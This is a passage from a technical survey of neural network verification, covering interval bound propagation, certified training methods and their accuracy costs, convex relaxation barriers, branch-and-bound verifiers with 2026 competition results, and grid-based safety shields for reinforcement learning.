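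The same three researchers proved two limits in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021). The first is that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a valid specification over those points that IBP cannot prove. The second is that for any radius α below 1, there is a set of at most on the order of 1/α points, spaced 2 apart, that no network with a single hidden layer, such as f, can classify in a way that IBP proves robust at radius α.

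The 2020 theorem and the three-point limit are compatible because the network is chosen at a different stage in each. In the theorem, the designer picks a network to suit a known function and tolerance. In the limit, the network is fixed first, and the specification can then be chosen to target its weakness. Neither result shows whether training will find a suitable network of practical size.

### Training a network to suit its checker

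Certified training searches for such a network automatically. All training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss L, which is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. For robustness, one would like to minimise the worst loss over all permitted versions of each training image, but finding the worst version is as hard as exact verification. Adversarial training settles for L_adv, the loss at an altered image that an attack has found. The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly shifts the image in a direction that raises the loss. Certified training uses L_ver, the loss that results when the correct label gets its lowest output under IBP and the other labels get their highest. The true worst case lies between the two:

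L_adv ≤ L_worst ≤ L_ver.

Minimising L_ver drives the network towards weights that keep the intervals narrow. Every weight adds to the radius, so the weights are more restricted than in an ordinary network, and the network makes more mistakes even on unaltered images.

Two newer methods soften the pressure. SABR, from 2023, propagates a smaller box. It runs PGD to find an adversarial example and places a box of radius τε around it, with τ between 0 and 1, shifting the centre if necessary so that the box stays within the permitted region. MTL-IBP, from 2024, minimises a weighted average of the two losses:

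α L_ver + (1 − α) L_adv.

The best weight α depends strongly on the radius. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) used α = 0.004 for MTL-IBP at radius 2/255 and α = 0.5 at 8/255.

With either method, a low training loss no longer proves robustness, because it may be smaller than the true worst-case loss. The certificates are still sound because a separate verifier issues them after training. Recent studies usually use a complete verifier with a time limit of 10 to 17 minutes per image.

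The choice of final verifier matters a great deal at the small radius. Kaulen and colleagues list two certified accuracies at each radius for MTL-IBP as its developers published it. At 2/255, a quick incomplete verifier certified 51.4 per cent of the test images and a complete one certified 63.2 per cent. The specification and the clean accuracy were the same for both verifiers, so the quick one falsely rejected at least 11.8 per cent of the images. At 8/255, the two figures were 34.6 and 35.4 per cent.

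### Why loose bounds often train better

IBP gives the loosest bounds of the common methods, yet networks trained with tighter bounds usually perform worse. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović et al., 2021) offers an explanation. Training uses the slope of the loss to choose each small change to the weights. The slope is a poor guide if the bound jumps when a weight changes slightly, or if it is too sensitive to such changes.

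In tests on networks for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, CROWN had more jumps than the other methods. CROWN encloses each ReLU between two straight lines, and it jumps because it switches from one lower line to another depending on the range of the unit's input. DeepZ, another tight method, had no jumps but became highly sensitive very early in training, and it trained badly. Interval bounds consist of sums, absolute values and ReLUs, none of which jump.

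On this account, intervals have an advantage only because they are easier to optimise, and that advantage could shrink if researchers found better ways to train on tight bounds. De Palma notes that networks trained on tighter bounds can represent more, and that some recent work tries to make them easier to train. After training, the weights no longer change, so the slope is irrelevant and complete verifiers use the tighter bounds.

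### Accuracy with and without certificates

The usual test is CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network labels correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that the network labels correctly and for which the verifier proves that no change to the image within the radius can alter the network's label.

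The table gives percentages from four 2026 papers. The undefended network is a ResNet-18, with its accuracy taken from Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*. All the others are CNN7, a seven-layer network that is standard in certified training. The figures for IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP are from Kaulen and colleagues, those for adversarial training and CC-Dist from De Palma, and those for AD-CERT from Melis and colleagues. CC-Dist and AD-CERT use interval training and also train the network to imitate an adversarially trained one. De Palma ran the complete verifier on only 500 images for the adversarially trained networks because it takes so long on them.

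| Training | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended (ResNet-18) | 93.0 | not given | 93.0 | not given |
| Adversarial | 88.2 | 1.2 | 78.2 | 0.0 |
| IBP | 71.4 | 55.5 | 52.6 | 35.1 |
| SABR | 82.0 | 64.1 | 54.9 | 35.0 |
| MTL-IBP | 79.9 | 64.5 | 54.2 | 35.3 |
| CC-Dist | 81.6 | 64.4 | 55.2 | 35.1 |
| AD-CERT | 79.2 | 65.1 | 53.7 | 35.8 |

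### Where the lost accuracy goes

At radius 8/255, clean accuracy falls by 38 points between the undefended ResNet-18 and CC-Dist. A rough division looks like this:

- Interval training accounts for about 23 points. This is the difference between De Palma's adversarially trained CNN7 and the certified CNN7 that learned from it.
- Robustness itself accounts for about 8 points. Bunzel compared 41 adversarially trained networks with undefended ones of exactly the same architecture and found an average loss of 7.9 points at this radius.
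- The remaining 7 points probably come from using the simple seven-layer network.

The last two figures are the least certain. None of the four papers gives the accuracy of an undefended CNN7, so there is no direct way to divide the 15-point gap between the ResNet-18 and the adversarially trained CNN7. Individual networks in Bunzel's comparison lost between 2 and 16 points. If the starting point is a WideResNet-28-10, which reaches 96.0 per cent without a defence, the remainder grows from 7 points to 10.

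The 23-point loss is a more reliable figure, because the two networks compared have the same architecture and data. The same comparison by Melis and colleagues gives 20 or 25 points, depending on which of two accuracies in their paper is used for the adversarially trained network. But some of this loss may be a trade for real robustness. AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, fails to fool De Palma's adversarially trained network on 41.6 per cent of the images, compared with 36.8 per cent for the certified one. However, other attacks might succeed where AutoAttack fails, so the true robustness of the adversarially trained network could be far below 41.6 per cent.

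At radius 2/255, the certified network is 7 points less accurate than the adversarially trained one, which is 5 points less accurate than the ResNet-18. Bunzel has no data for this radius, so it is unclear how much of the 5-point gap comes from robustness and how much from architecture.

The final verifier falsely rejects few images when the network is trained with CC-Dist. At 8/255, AutoAttack fails on 36.4 per cent of the images and the verifier certifies 35.1 per cent, so at most 1.4 per cent (calculated before rounding) are false rejections. At 2/255 the limit is 6.2 per cent. A network whose training ignored the verifier gets almost no certificates, however robust it may be. At 2/255, attacks on the adversarially trained network fail on 73 per cent of the images, but the verifier certifies only about 1 per cent.

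Treating the choice of network as a separate loss may understate the loss caused by the intervals. Adversarial training benefits from very large networks. The most robust network in Bunzel's comparison, a WideResNet-94-16, has a clean accuracy of 93.6 per cent and withstands attacks at 8/255 on 75.3 per cent of the images. Interval training has not benefited in the same way, and one likely reason is that the error of the intervals grows with the number of layers. When De Palma used CC-Dist at 2/255 on a deeper network, PreActResNet18, its clean accuracy was 74.0 per cent, compared with 81.6 per cent for CNN7. Its certified accuracy was 53.6 per cent, but only a quick verifier was available for it. If intervals keep engineers from using deeper networks, the 7 points are also part of the loss caused by the intervals.

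Bunzel argues that a company might accept a loss of 2 points as an insurance premium, but that a loss of 10 points could make a model unusable. By that standard, few companies would accept a certified network at 8/255, and they would probably use an uncertified one instead.

### How much the methods have improved

Kaulen and colleagues ran 300 training trials per method on each benchmark to find the Pareto front, the set of results where neither clean nor certified accuracy can rise without the other falling. Poor tuning had hurt the older methods most. At 2/255, plain IBP's clean accuracy rose from the 66.8 per cent published in 2021 to 71.4 per cent, and its certified accuracy rose from 52.9 to 55.5 per cent. CROWN-IBP, a 2020 variant that uses a tighter bound for the final output, had reached 67.6 per cent clean and 57.1 per cent certified accuracy in an earlier comparison and now reached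 76.3 and 60.9 per cent.

SABR and MTL-IBP still score 8 to 11 points higher than plain IBP on both measures at this radius. At 8/255 the methods perform almost equally, and all four contribute to the joint Pareto front. The best published certified accuracy for plain IBP in 2021 was 35.0 per cent, and AD-CERT reached 35.8 per cent in 2026, a gain of less than one point after five years of work on these networks.

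Even these figures are somewhat too high, because researchers in this field commonly tune their methods on the same test images used for the final score. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate images, all the results were worse at 2/255 and almost all were worse at 8/255.

The most recent gains come from distillation, in which one network (the student) learns to imitate another (the teacher). Both new methods use an adversarially trained CNN7 as the teacher, which is accurate but nearly impossible to certify. In CC-Dist, the student imitates the values that the teacher computes just before its last layer. De Palma repeated the training six times with and without the teacher. At 2/255, the teacher raised clean accuracy from 79.8 to 81.6 per cent and certified accuracy from 63.5 to 64.4 per cent. At 8/255, clean accuracy rose by one point and certified accuracy did not change measurably.

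AD-CERT uses the teacher's output probabilities P_t instead. Its loss is

(1 − α) KL(P_t(x) ‖ P_s(x_adv)) + α L_ver,

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ. The student's probabilities P_s for an attacked image should match the teacher's for the original. Ordinary adversarial training always rewards a still larger lead for the correct label, whereas the teacher's probabilities set a finite target. Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes the loss smoother.

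AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy in the table at both radii, but its lead over the best results of Kaulen and colleagues is only about half a point. They regard differences of up to half a point as insignificant, because repeated runs of the same method can vary by that much. Comparisons between the two distillation methods also depend on tuning. When Melis and colleagues ran CC-Dist themselves at 2/255, it certified 59.8 per cent of the images, more than 5 points below AD-CERT. De Palma's average for CC-Dist is higher, at 64.4 per cent.

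A different kind of network can exceed 36 per cent certified accuracy at the larger radius. SortNet, from 2022, is built to limit how far its outputs can move when the input moves. According to Melis and colleagues, it reaches 40.4 per cent certified accuracy at 8/255, with 54.8 per cent clean accuracy. At least 4 points of the interval-trained networks' shortfall in certified accuracy are therefore not due to the specification. At 2/255, though, SortNet certifies only 56.9 per cent.

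### Networks that read long sequences

An image passes through a fixed number of layers, so the intervals can widen only so many times. A recurrent model reads a sequence one item at a time and updates an internal state h at each step,

hₜ = Tₜhₜ₋₁ + uₜ,

where the matrix Tₜ determines how much of the old state remains and uₜ is the new input. Over a long text, IBP has to carry its intervals through thousands of steps. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, worked out when the error accumulates.

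In Mamba and minGRU, two recent designs, each component of the state has its own non-negative factor and does not mix with the others, so once the verifier has intervals for the factors and inputs of each step, the recurrence adds no further error. The final bounds can still be loose because the verifier loses precision when computing those intervals. This loss was large in the ordinarily trained models that Xie and Alanwar examined.

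If the update rotates the state, the intervals can grow without limit even though the state itself stays small. Xie and Alanwar give an example with two components and an input x between −ε and ε:

h₁′ = 0.6(h₁ + h₂) + 0.5x

h₂′ = 0.6(h₂ − h₁) + 0.5x.

Each step turns the old state by 45 degrees and shrinks it by 15 per cent before adding the input, so the state never gets farther than 4.7ε from zero. IBP ignores the minus sign and the fact that h₁ and h₂ depend on the same earlier inputs. If both components have radius r, the next radius under IBP is 1.2r + 0.5ε. The radius reaches 13ε after ten steps and more than 22,000ε after fifty. The error has the same cause as in the network f, but here it compounds with each step. Disks suit rotations better than boxes, and a verifier that tracks a disk here keeps the disk's radius within 4.7ε.

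For the LSTM, an older recurrent design, they constructed a two-unit example in which small disturbances die out, yet the interval for the state approaches a width of at least 0.94 however small ε is. An LSTM's state always lies between −1 and 1, so such an interval is nearly useless.

Training on the bound helps here too, but not reliably. On one task, small minGRU-type models trained on a certificate that holds for any number of repetitions of a context kept clean accuracy above 80 per cent in every run, but Mamba fell below 78 per cent in two of three runs.

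### What a certificate is worth in deployment

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certificates do not yet make a deployed model secure. A certificate guarantees that the label is stable, not that it is correct. A classifier that gives every image the same label would receive a certificate for every image. Certified accuracy avoids this problem by counting only correct labels, but nobody knows the correct label once the model is deployed. An image can also receive a certificate after an attacker has altered it.

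This objection has a partial answer. Suppose an attacker can change each value by at most ε, and the altered image x′ has a certificate with radius ε. The original image then lies within the certified region around x′, so the network gives both images the same label and the attack fails, although the label may have been wrong from the start. Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds against attackers who stay within the limit.

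Real attackers can change an image by more than 8/255, and they can rotate or shift it, which usually changes many pixel values by far more than ε. An exact verifier would not rule out these attacks either, because the weakness is in the specification φ and not in the approximation. The guarantee from interval training at 8/255, which lowers accuracy by 23 points, therefore covers only one narrow class of attacks.

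Cullen and colleagues also warn that an attacker who can read the certificates learns where adversarial examples cannot be and can search elsewhere. They therefore advise showing certificates only to trusted users. They add that a company that believes its model is certified against attack may see no need for other security measures.

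## Convex relaxations and the networks they cannot certify

A convex relaxation keeps part of the dependence between units, which interval bounds ignore. It describes each ReLU by linear inequalities and searches for the worst output that satisfies all of them. The resulting bounds are tighter than interval bounds but take longer to compute, and they still fail to certify many robust networks.

### The triangle relaxation

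Let z be the input of a ReLU unit, y its output, and l and u the limits between which z lies. If l is at least zero, then y = z, and if u is at most zero, then y = 0. In both cases the unit is linear and needs no approximation. A unit is unstable if l is negative and u is positive. For unstable units, the triangle relaxation replaces the equation y = max(0, z) with three inequalities:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

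Together they describe a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) credit this relaxation to a 2017 paper by Ehlers. The triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the graph of the ReLU, so no other convex relaxation of a single unit and its input can be tighter.

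The weighted sums in a network are already linear equations. Once the verifier replaces each unstable ReLU with a triangle, finding the smallest margin between the correct label and another label is a linear program, which standard solvers handle efficiently. The verifier solves one program for each wrong label and certifies the image if every minimum is positive.

For the network f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) with x between −1 and 1, the true range is 0 to 0.5 and interval bounds give −1 to 1. The limits are −1 and 1 for the first unit and −3 and 1 for the second, so the inequalities for their outputs y₁ and y₂ are

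y₁ ≥ 0, y₁ ≥ x and y₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2

y₂ ≥ 0, y₂ ≥ 2x − 1 and y₂ ≤ (x + 1)/2.

The largest possible value of y₁ − y₂ at a given x is (x + 1)/2 − max(0, 2x − 1). This expression rises until x = 0.5 and then falls, so the upper bound is 0.75. The smallest value is max(0, x) − (x + 1)/2, which reaches its minimum of −0.5 at x = 0.

Suppose the specification requires the output to stay below 0.6. The network satisfies it, but the verifier falsely rejects the network because its upper bound is 0.75. The solver reaches that bound at x = 0.5, with y₁ = 0.75 and y₂ = 0. The real unit gives y₁ = 0.5 for that input, so the solver's point lies in the area that the triangle adds.

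Even linear programs are too slow for large networks, because the verifier first needs l and u for every unit, and computing them tightly takes two more programs per unit. Faster methods such as CROWN keep only one lower line, y ≥ az, with a slope a between 0 and 1. They can then substitute backwards from the output to the input without a solver. For the example this gives

f(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 − a(2x − 1) = 0.5 + a + (0.5 − 2a)x,

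which is at most 0.5 + a + |0.5 − 2a|. With a = 0 the bound is 1, no better than with intervals, and with a = 1 it is 3. With a = 1/4 it is 0.75, the same as the linear program's. A refinement called α-CROWN searches for good slopes automatically.

### Splitting the input

If the verifier splits the input range at x = 0 and treats each half separately, the error disappears:

- For x between −1 and 0, both units receive negative inputs, so f(x) = 0.
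- For x between 0 and 1, the first unit outputs exactly x. The second receives a value between −1 and 1, so its inequalities become y₂ ≥ 0, y₂ ≥ 2x − 1 and y₂ ≤ x. The upper bound is the maximum of x − max(0, 2x − 1), which is 0.5 at x = 0.5. The lower bound is x − x = 0.

The combined range is 0 to 0.5, which is exact and proves that the output stays below 0.6. This split does not improve the overall interval bound, because on the right half both units still range from 0 to 1. Proving the same requirement with interval bounds takes at least three pieces. For example, cuts at 0.59 and 0.77 give upper bounds of 0.59, 0.59 and 0.46. A tighter relaxation takes longer on each piece but can require fewer pieces.

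### The convex relaxation barrier

By 2019, researchers had published many verifiers based on linear relaxations, each somewhat tighter or faster than the last. Salman and colleagues showed that nearly all of them fit into one framework, in which the verifier relaxes each layer separately. Some of these tools work with the dual, a related maximisation problem in which every candidate solution gives a valid lower bound. Salman and colleagues proved that these dual methods also cannot give tighter bounds than the best layer-by-layer relaxation. For ReLU networks, this best relaxation uses the triangle with the tightest possible bounds l and u for each unit.

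To measure how much this limit matters, they computed the best relaxation exactly on a cluster of 1,000 machines, using more than 22 CPU-years. The networks classified images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. Some were fully connected, with one hidden layer of 500 units or two of 100, and others were convolutional. The table gives results for the network with two hidden layers of 100 units on MNIST, as percentages of the test images. Pixel values run from 0 to 1. The exact solver ran for up to an hour on each image.

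| Training | ε | Mislabelled or broken by an attack | Proved by a quick relaxation | Proved by the best relaxation | Proved by an exact solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.4 | 24.2 | 34.3 | 51.3 |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 15.9 | 28.7 | 38.4 | 65.6 |
| Adapted to the relaxation | 0.1 | 13.4 | 81.7 | 82.8 | 85.6 |

For the adversarially trained network, the best relaxation leaves 46 per cent of the images undecided. At least 27 per cent of all the images are false rejections, because the exact solver proved the network robust on them and the relaxation could not. The specification and the network are the same in both cases, so this share directly measures the loss from using the relaxation. The true share could be higher, because the solver ran out of time on 18 per cent of the images.

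The price is much lower for a network trained to suit the relaxation, at just under 3 per cent of the images. That network mislabels 4.1 per cent of the unaltered digits, compared with 3.3 per cent for the adversarially trained network and 2.1 per cent for the ordinary one. Salman and colleagues accept that the barrier may not matter when a network can be trained this way.

They also measured the gap in radius, using ten images from each dataset. For the ordinary and adversarially trained networks on MNIST, the smallest change that made an attack succeed was 1.5 to 5 times as large as the largest change they could certify. On CIFAR-10 the factor was between 1.5 and 2 for all networks.

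### Describing units together

The barrier applies to relaxations that treat each ReLU on its own and use only the bounds on its input. In 2020, Tjandraatmadja and colleagues tightened single-neuron relaxations by relating a unit's output to each value that feeds into it, not just to their weighted sum. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) gives an example of what such constraints can add, although it classes them as multi-neuron. The network x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) computes the larger of two numbers between 0 and 1. The triangle relaxation limits the ReLU's output c to (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. This limits the network's output to (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 when both inputs are 1. Relating c to x₁ and x₂ separately gives c ≤ x₁ and c ≤ 1 − x₂. The second inequality limits the network's output to x₂ + (1 − x₂) = 1, its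 true maximum. However, the number of such inequalities can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

Multi-neuron relaxations describe the outputs of several units jointly. The first, k-ReLU, was introduced by Singh and colleagues in 2019 and handles up to k unstable units at a time. In the network f, the tightest joint description of the two units includes the inequality y₁ − y₂ ≤ 0.5, which proves the requirement without splitting. Grouping more units can always make these relaxations tighter, so no experiment could show whether they would eventually overcome the barrier.

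### A barrier for every convex relaxation

Mao and colleagues settled the question with a proof, which they have since had a computer check in the proof language Lean. Take any convex polytope X of inputs (a region with flat faces, such as all images within ε of x₀), any error T > 0 and any fraction α < 1. Then there is a ReLU network with some number L of layers such that

(lower bound from the relaxation) ≤ (true minimum on X) − T,

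even if the relaxation describes every group of αL consecutive layers as tightly as a convex set can. The same holds for upper bounds. With α = 1 the bounds are exact, but the relaxation must then describe the whole network in one step, which amounts to solving the original problem.

A small network shows why this happens when the relaxation takes one layer at a time. Two inputs between −1 and 1 enter a ReLU layer that computes

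u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5) and u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5).

The possible pairs (u₁, u₂) fill a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus two spikes along the axes to (2, 0) and (0, 2). The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is at least 1 for all these pairs. But any convex set that contains the tips of both spikes also contains their midpoint, (1, 1), where the expression is 0. The relaxation therefore gives a lower bound of 0 or less, however many units it describes together.

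Multiplying the output by a large constant makes the error as large as desired. To defeat relaxations that span several layers, Mao and colleagues separate the two parts of the network with layers that pass the values on unchanged, adding enough of them that no group of αL layers reaches from one part to the other.

For any given relaxation of this kind, the theorem provides a network that the relaxation cannot certify, but it does not show how often trained networks have this structure. The measurements by Salman and colleagues are better evidence of this, though they cover only single-neuron relaxations and small networks.

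### Two ways to make the bounds exact

Mao and colleagues prove that the tightest layer-by-layer relaxation becomes exact if the designer adds suitable units to the network. These units clip the output to its true range without changing the network's behaviour on X. In the running example, 0.5 − ReLU(0.5 − f(x)) always equals f(x), and even interval bounds show that it never exceeds 0.5. A polynomial number of extra units is enough for any network. But the designer must know the exact range beforehand, which is what the verifier was supposed to find.

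They say single-neuron relaxations cannot achieve this, and cite a proof that the triangle relaxation cannot give exact bounds for any network that computes the larger of two numbers. That claim is too strong for a single fixed region. The network 1 − ReLU(1 − x₂ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)) computes the larger number on the unit square, and the triangle relaxation gives its exact range, 0 to 1. The contrast with single-neuron relaxations can hold only if the same network must also have exact bounds on smaller regions within the square.

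The alternative is to partition the inputs, as in the split at x = 0. If every piece is a convex polytope and remains one after each layer, the tightest layer-by-layer relaxation is exact on every piece. However, the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of unstable units. Mao and colleagues also compared how many pieces a verifier needs in the worst case to guarantee exact bounds. The tightest layer-by-layer relaxation never needs more pieces than a single-neuron relaxation, and in one example it needs exponentially fewer. But it requires so much computation on each piece that using fewer pieces may not save time.

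### Branch and bound

Branch and bound turns partitioning into a practical method. Implementations differ, but a typical verifier proceeds as follows:

1. It runs an attack. If the attack finds a counterexample, the network violates the specification and the search ends.
2. It computes bounds with a fast relaxation. If they prove the property on the current piece, the verifier closes that piece.
3. Otherwise it picks an unstable unit and splits the piece into two cases, one in which the unit's input is at most zero and one in which it is at least zero. The unit is linear in both cases, so its triangle disappears.
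4. It repeats these steps until no piece is open, a counterexample turns up or the time runs out.

When a network has only a few inputs, the verifier often splits the input range instead. In the example, the two kinds of split are the same because the first unit's input is x.

Branch and bound splits the problem into at most 2ⁿ pieces, where n is the number of unstable units, until every unit is linear within each piece and a linear program gives the exact answer. Given unlimited time, it therefore never rejects a safe network. The splitting adds computing time, however, so under a time limit some safe networks still go without a certificate. Most of the recent improvement has come from resolving pieces after fewer splits and processing many pieces at once on graphics processors.

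The ACAS Xu benchmark consists of 45 small networks, each with 300 units, that advise aircraft on how to turn to avoid a collision. The original verification attempts took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 of the benchmark's questions within a limit of about two minutes per question, and the leading tool needed a few seconds for most of them.

### What verifiers could settle in 2026

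The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020, on rented computers of equal cost. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Under the rules described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025), a correct answer earns 10 points, an incorrect one loses 150 and an undecided instance scores zero. This scoring favours soundness over completeness, which is appropriate for a safety check, because a tool gains on average from guessing only if its chance of being wrong is below 1 in 16.

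α,β-CROWN, which combines CROWN-style bounds with branch and bound, won VNN-COMP in 2025 and again in 2026, when the participating teams voted 24 benchmarks into the main track, up from 16 the year before. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that it correctly decided 3,164 of 3,373 instances, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. It left 208 undecided and got one wrong. The runner-up, vibecheck, decided 3,108 with no incorrect answers. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent.

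The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on some of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Instances | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 (photographs) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| safeNLP (sentences) | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
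| CORA (small images) | 0.6–1.1 million | 180 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| Certified training | not given | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The winner failed to answer 6 per cent of the instances correctly. That share depends heavily on the mix of benchmarks, and it rises to 9 per cent without the tiny safeNLP networks, which account for almost a third of all instances. The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The winner settled every instance for a network with 138 million parameters, although some of those instances concerned changes to a single pixel. It failed on 77 of 200 instances for vision transformers less than a thousandth of that size. The transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU, and the benchmark's designers had removed the instances that a simple relaxation could prove or an attack could break.

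Results from SuperSimple, another tool in the competition, help estimate how much splitting contributes, because it runs an attack and then α-CROWN but never splits. It proved 161 instances on safeNLP, compared with 418 for α,β-CROWN, and 54 on ACAS Xu, compared with 139. The relaxation alone therefore missed at least 61 per cent of the provable instances on each benchmark. But on a benchmark of malware classifiers, SuperSimple proved 120 of 121. It ran without a graphics processor, so slow hardware may explain some of its failures on larger networks.

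Certified networks also take a lot of time to verify. The networks in the certified-training benchmark use MTL-IBP, an interval-based training method. Before the competition, the benchmark's proposer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six such networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. About 5 per cent of the 60,000 runs reached the limit. The share was 6.6 per cent for a CNN7 trained on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255 and 14.3 per cent for a wider version. The wider network has a certified accuracy of 60.3 per cent and the narrower one 66.0 per cent. If all the undecided images turned out to be robust, the figures would be 74.6 and 72.6 per cent, so these runs do not show which network is more robust.

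### Living with an undecided network

An undecided result means the verifier found neither a proof nor a counterexample, so the network may be safe or unsafe. The exact solver proved robustness for more than half of the images that the best relaxation left undecided on the adversarially trained MNIST network. But failing to find a counterexample is weak evidence of safety. SoundnessBench, another part of the 2026 competition, includes synthetic networks with counterexamples that standard attacks are unlikely to find. SuperSimple's attack found none in 60 instances, while α,β-CROWN found 45.

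A claimed proof can also be wrong if the verifier has a bug. The organisers counted 94 answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth in 2026, as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. ACT reported all 200 vision-transformer instances as proved, far more than any other tool. No counterexample contradicts these claims, but the benchmark contains few if any instances that could expose an unsound verifier, and the organisers counted ten of ACT's answers on other benchmarks in the same way as NeuralSAT's 94.

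The easiest next step is to allow more time or try a second verifier. On TinyImageNet, for instance, vibecheck found one more counterexample than α,β-CROWN. If that fails, the engineer can retrain the network to suit the verifier and accept lower accuracy, or certify the existing network for smaller input changes. For the ordinary and adversarially trained MNIST networks of Salman and colleagues, those changes would be 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the ones an attack needs.

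Some tools offer a weaker, probabilistic guarantee instead. NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, can use conformal prediction, a statistical method that derives such a guarantee from sampled outputs. This method scales better to large networks, but it relaxes the specification φ itself, so a network that passes may still violate the original specification on some inputs.

If the specification only limits the size of an output, the engineer can enforce the limit directly. A network that computes 0.6 − ReLU(0.6 − f(x)) never outputs more than 0.6, and if f(x) already stays below 0.6, the extra unit changes nothing. Robustness has no equally simple fix, because the correct label is unknown once the classifier is in use. Anyone who needs a proof of robustness has to reject a network if the verifier cannot decide whether it is robust.

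## Shields that judge whole cells of states at once

Many shields for machines with continuous states divide the state space into a grid of boxes, called cells, before the machine runs, whereas a branch-and-bound verifier splits a region only where its bounds are too loose to decide. The shield makes the same decision for every state in a cell, which turns an infinite problem into a finite one. But a single dangerous state can make the shield forbid the whole cell, including any safe states in it.

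### Computing a shield on a grid

Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *UPPAAL COSHY*, present a tool that computes such shields automatically. Their main example is a ball that loses a random part of its speed at each bounce. Every 0.1 seconds a player may try to hit it, but a hit works only if the ball is at least 4 metres above the ground. The specification φ is that the ball never comes to rest. The tool proceeds as follows:

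1. It divides the range of positions and velocities into cells and marks every cell that lies wholly in the safe set.
2. For each cell and each action, it works out which cells the system could reach by the next decision, starting from anywhere in the cell.
3. It removes a marked cell if every action could lead to an unmarked one.
4. Each removal can leave other cells without a safe action, so the tool repeats step 3 until nothing changes.

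In each remaining cell, the shield permits exactly the actions that are sure to lead to another remaining cell. At least one such action always exists, so the system can stay in the remaining cells forever.

For the ball, the tool divided the states into 1,430,000 cells, using 1,300 velocity intervals, 550 position intervals and two modes (in the air or at rest). The computation took 218 seconds. A strategy trained only to save effort never hit the ball, and it came to rest in all 10,000 simulated runs. A strategy trained under the shield hit the ball about 35 times in two minutes, and none of 10,000 runs failed. The tool also merged neighbouring cells with the same permitted actions into 2,972 larger regions, which saves memory without changing any decision.

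Step 2 is undecidable for models as general as those the tool accepts, so the tool simulates the system from a few sample points in each cell (nine for the ball). Sampling can miss a transition to a dangerous cell, so the resulting shield may permit an unsafe action. The test runs give a statistical bound on this risk. With 99 per cent confidence, the ball comes to rest in at most 0.053 per cent of two-minute runs.

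### Most permissive on the grid, not in the world

Researchers often call a shield of this kind "maximally permissive". Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) explain in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* that such a shield disables an action exactly when allowing it would make safety impossible to guarantee. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview in *Communications of the ACM*, likewise lists not hindering safe actions as a characteristic of shields. Both descriptions hold for a finite model. If the model is a grid over a continuous system, the shield is only the most permissive among those that treat all states in a cell alike, and the most permissive shield for the real system may allow far more. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore defines soundness and approximate optimality for the original system, although it computes its shield on a finite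 abstraction.

The difference comes from the order of two conditions, as in SPICE. The exact check requires a safe action for each state, which can differ between states, whereas the grid requires a single action that is safe for every state in the cell. The grid also doesn't record where in a cell the system arrived, so it has to assume the worst position at each step.

*Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which no cell is judged safe. A point circles the origin at a constant distance, turning by about 69 degrees between checks. A round obstacle is centered on the origin, so a point that starts outside it can never hit it. The grid divides the plane from −2 to 2 in each direction into 16 square cells with sides of length 1.

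- The four central cells touch the obstacle, so they are unsafe from the start.
- Eight cells share a side with a central cell. Each contains a point that moves into a central cell, such as (1, 0), which moves to (0.36, −0.93). The first pass removes all eight.
- In one of the four corner cells, (1, 1) moves to (1.29, −0.57), which lies in a cell that the first pass removed. The other corners are in the same position, so the second pass removes all four.

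The approximation has now ruled out every safe state. A finer grid could help, but a change of coordinates works better. If the grid divides the plane by angle and by distance from the centre, each point stays in its own ring, and the approximation rules out only the rings that touch the obstacle.

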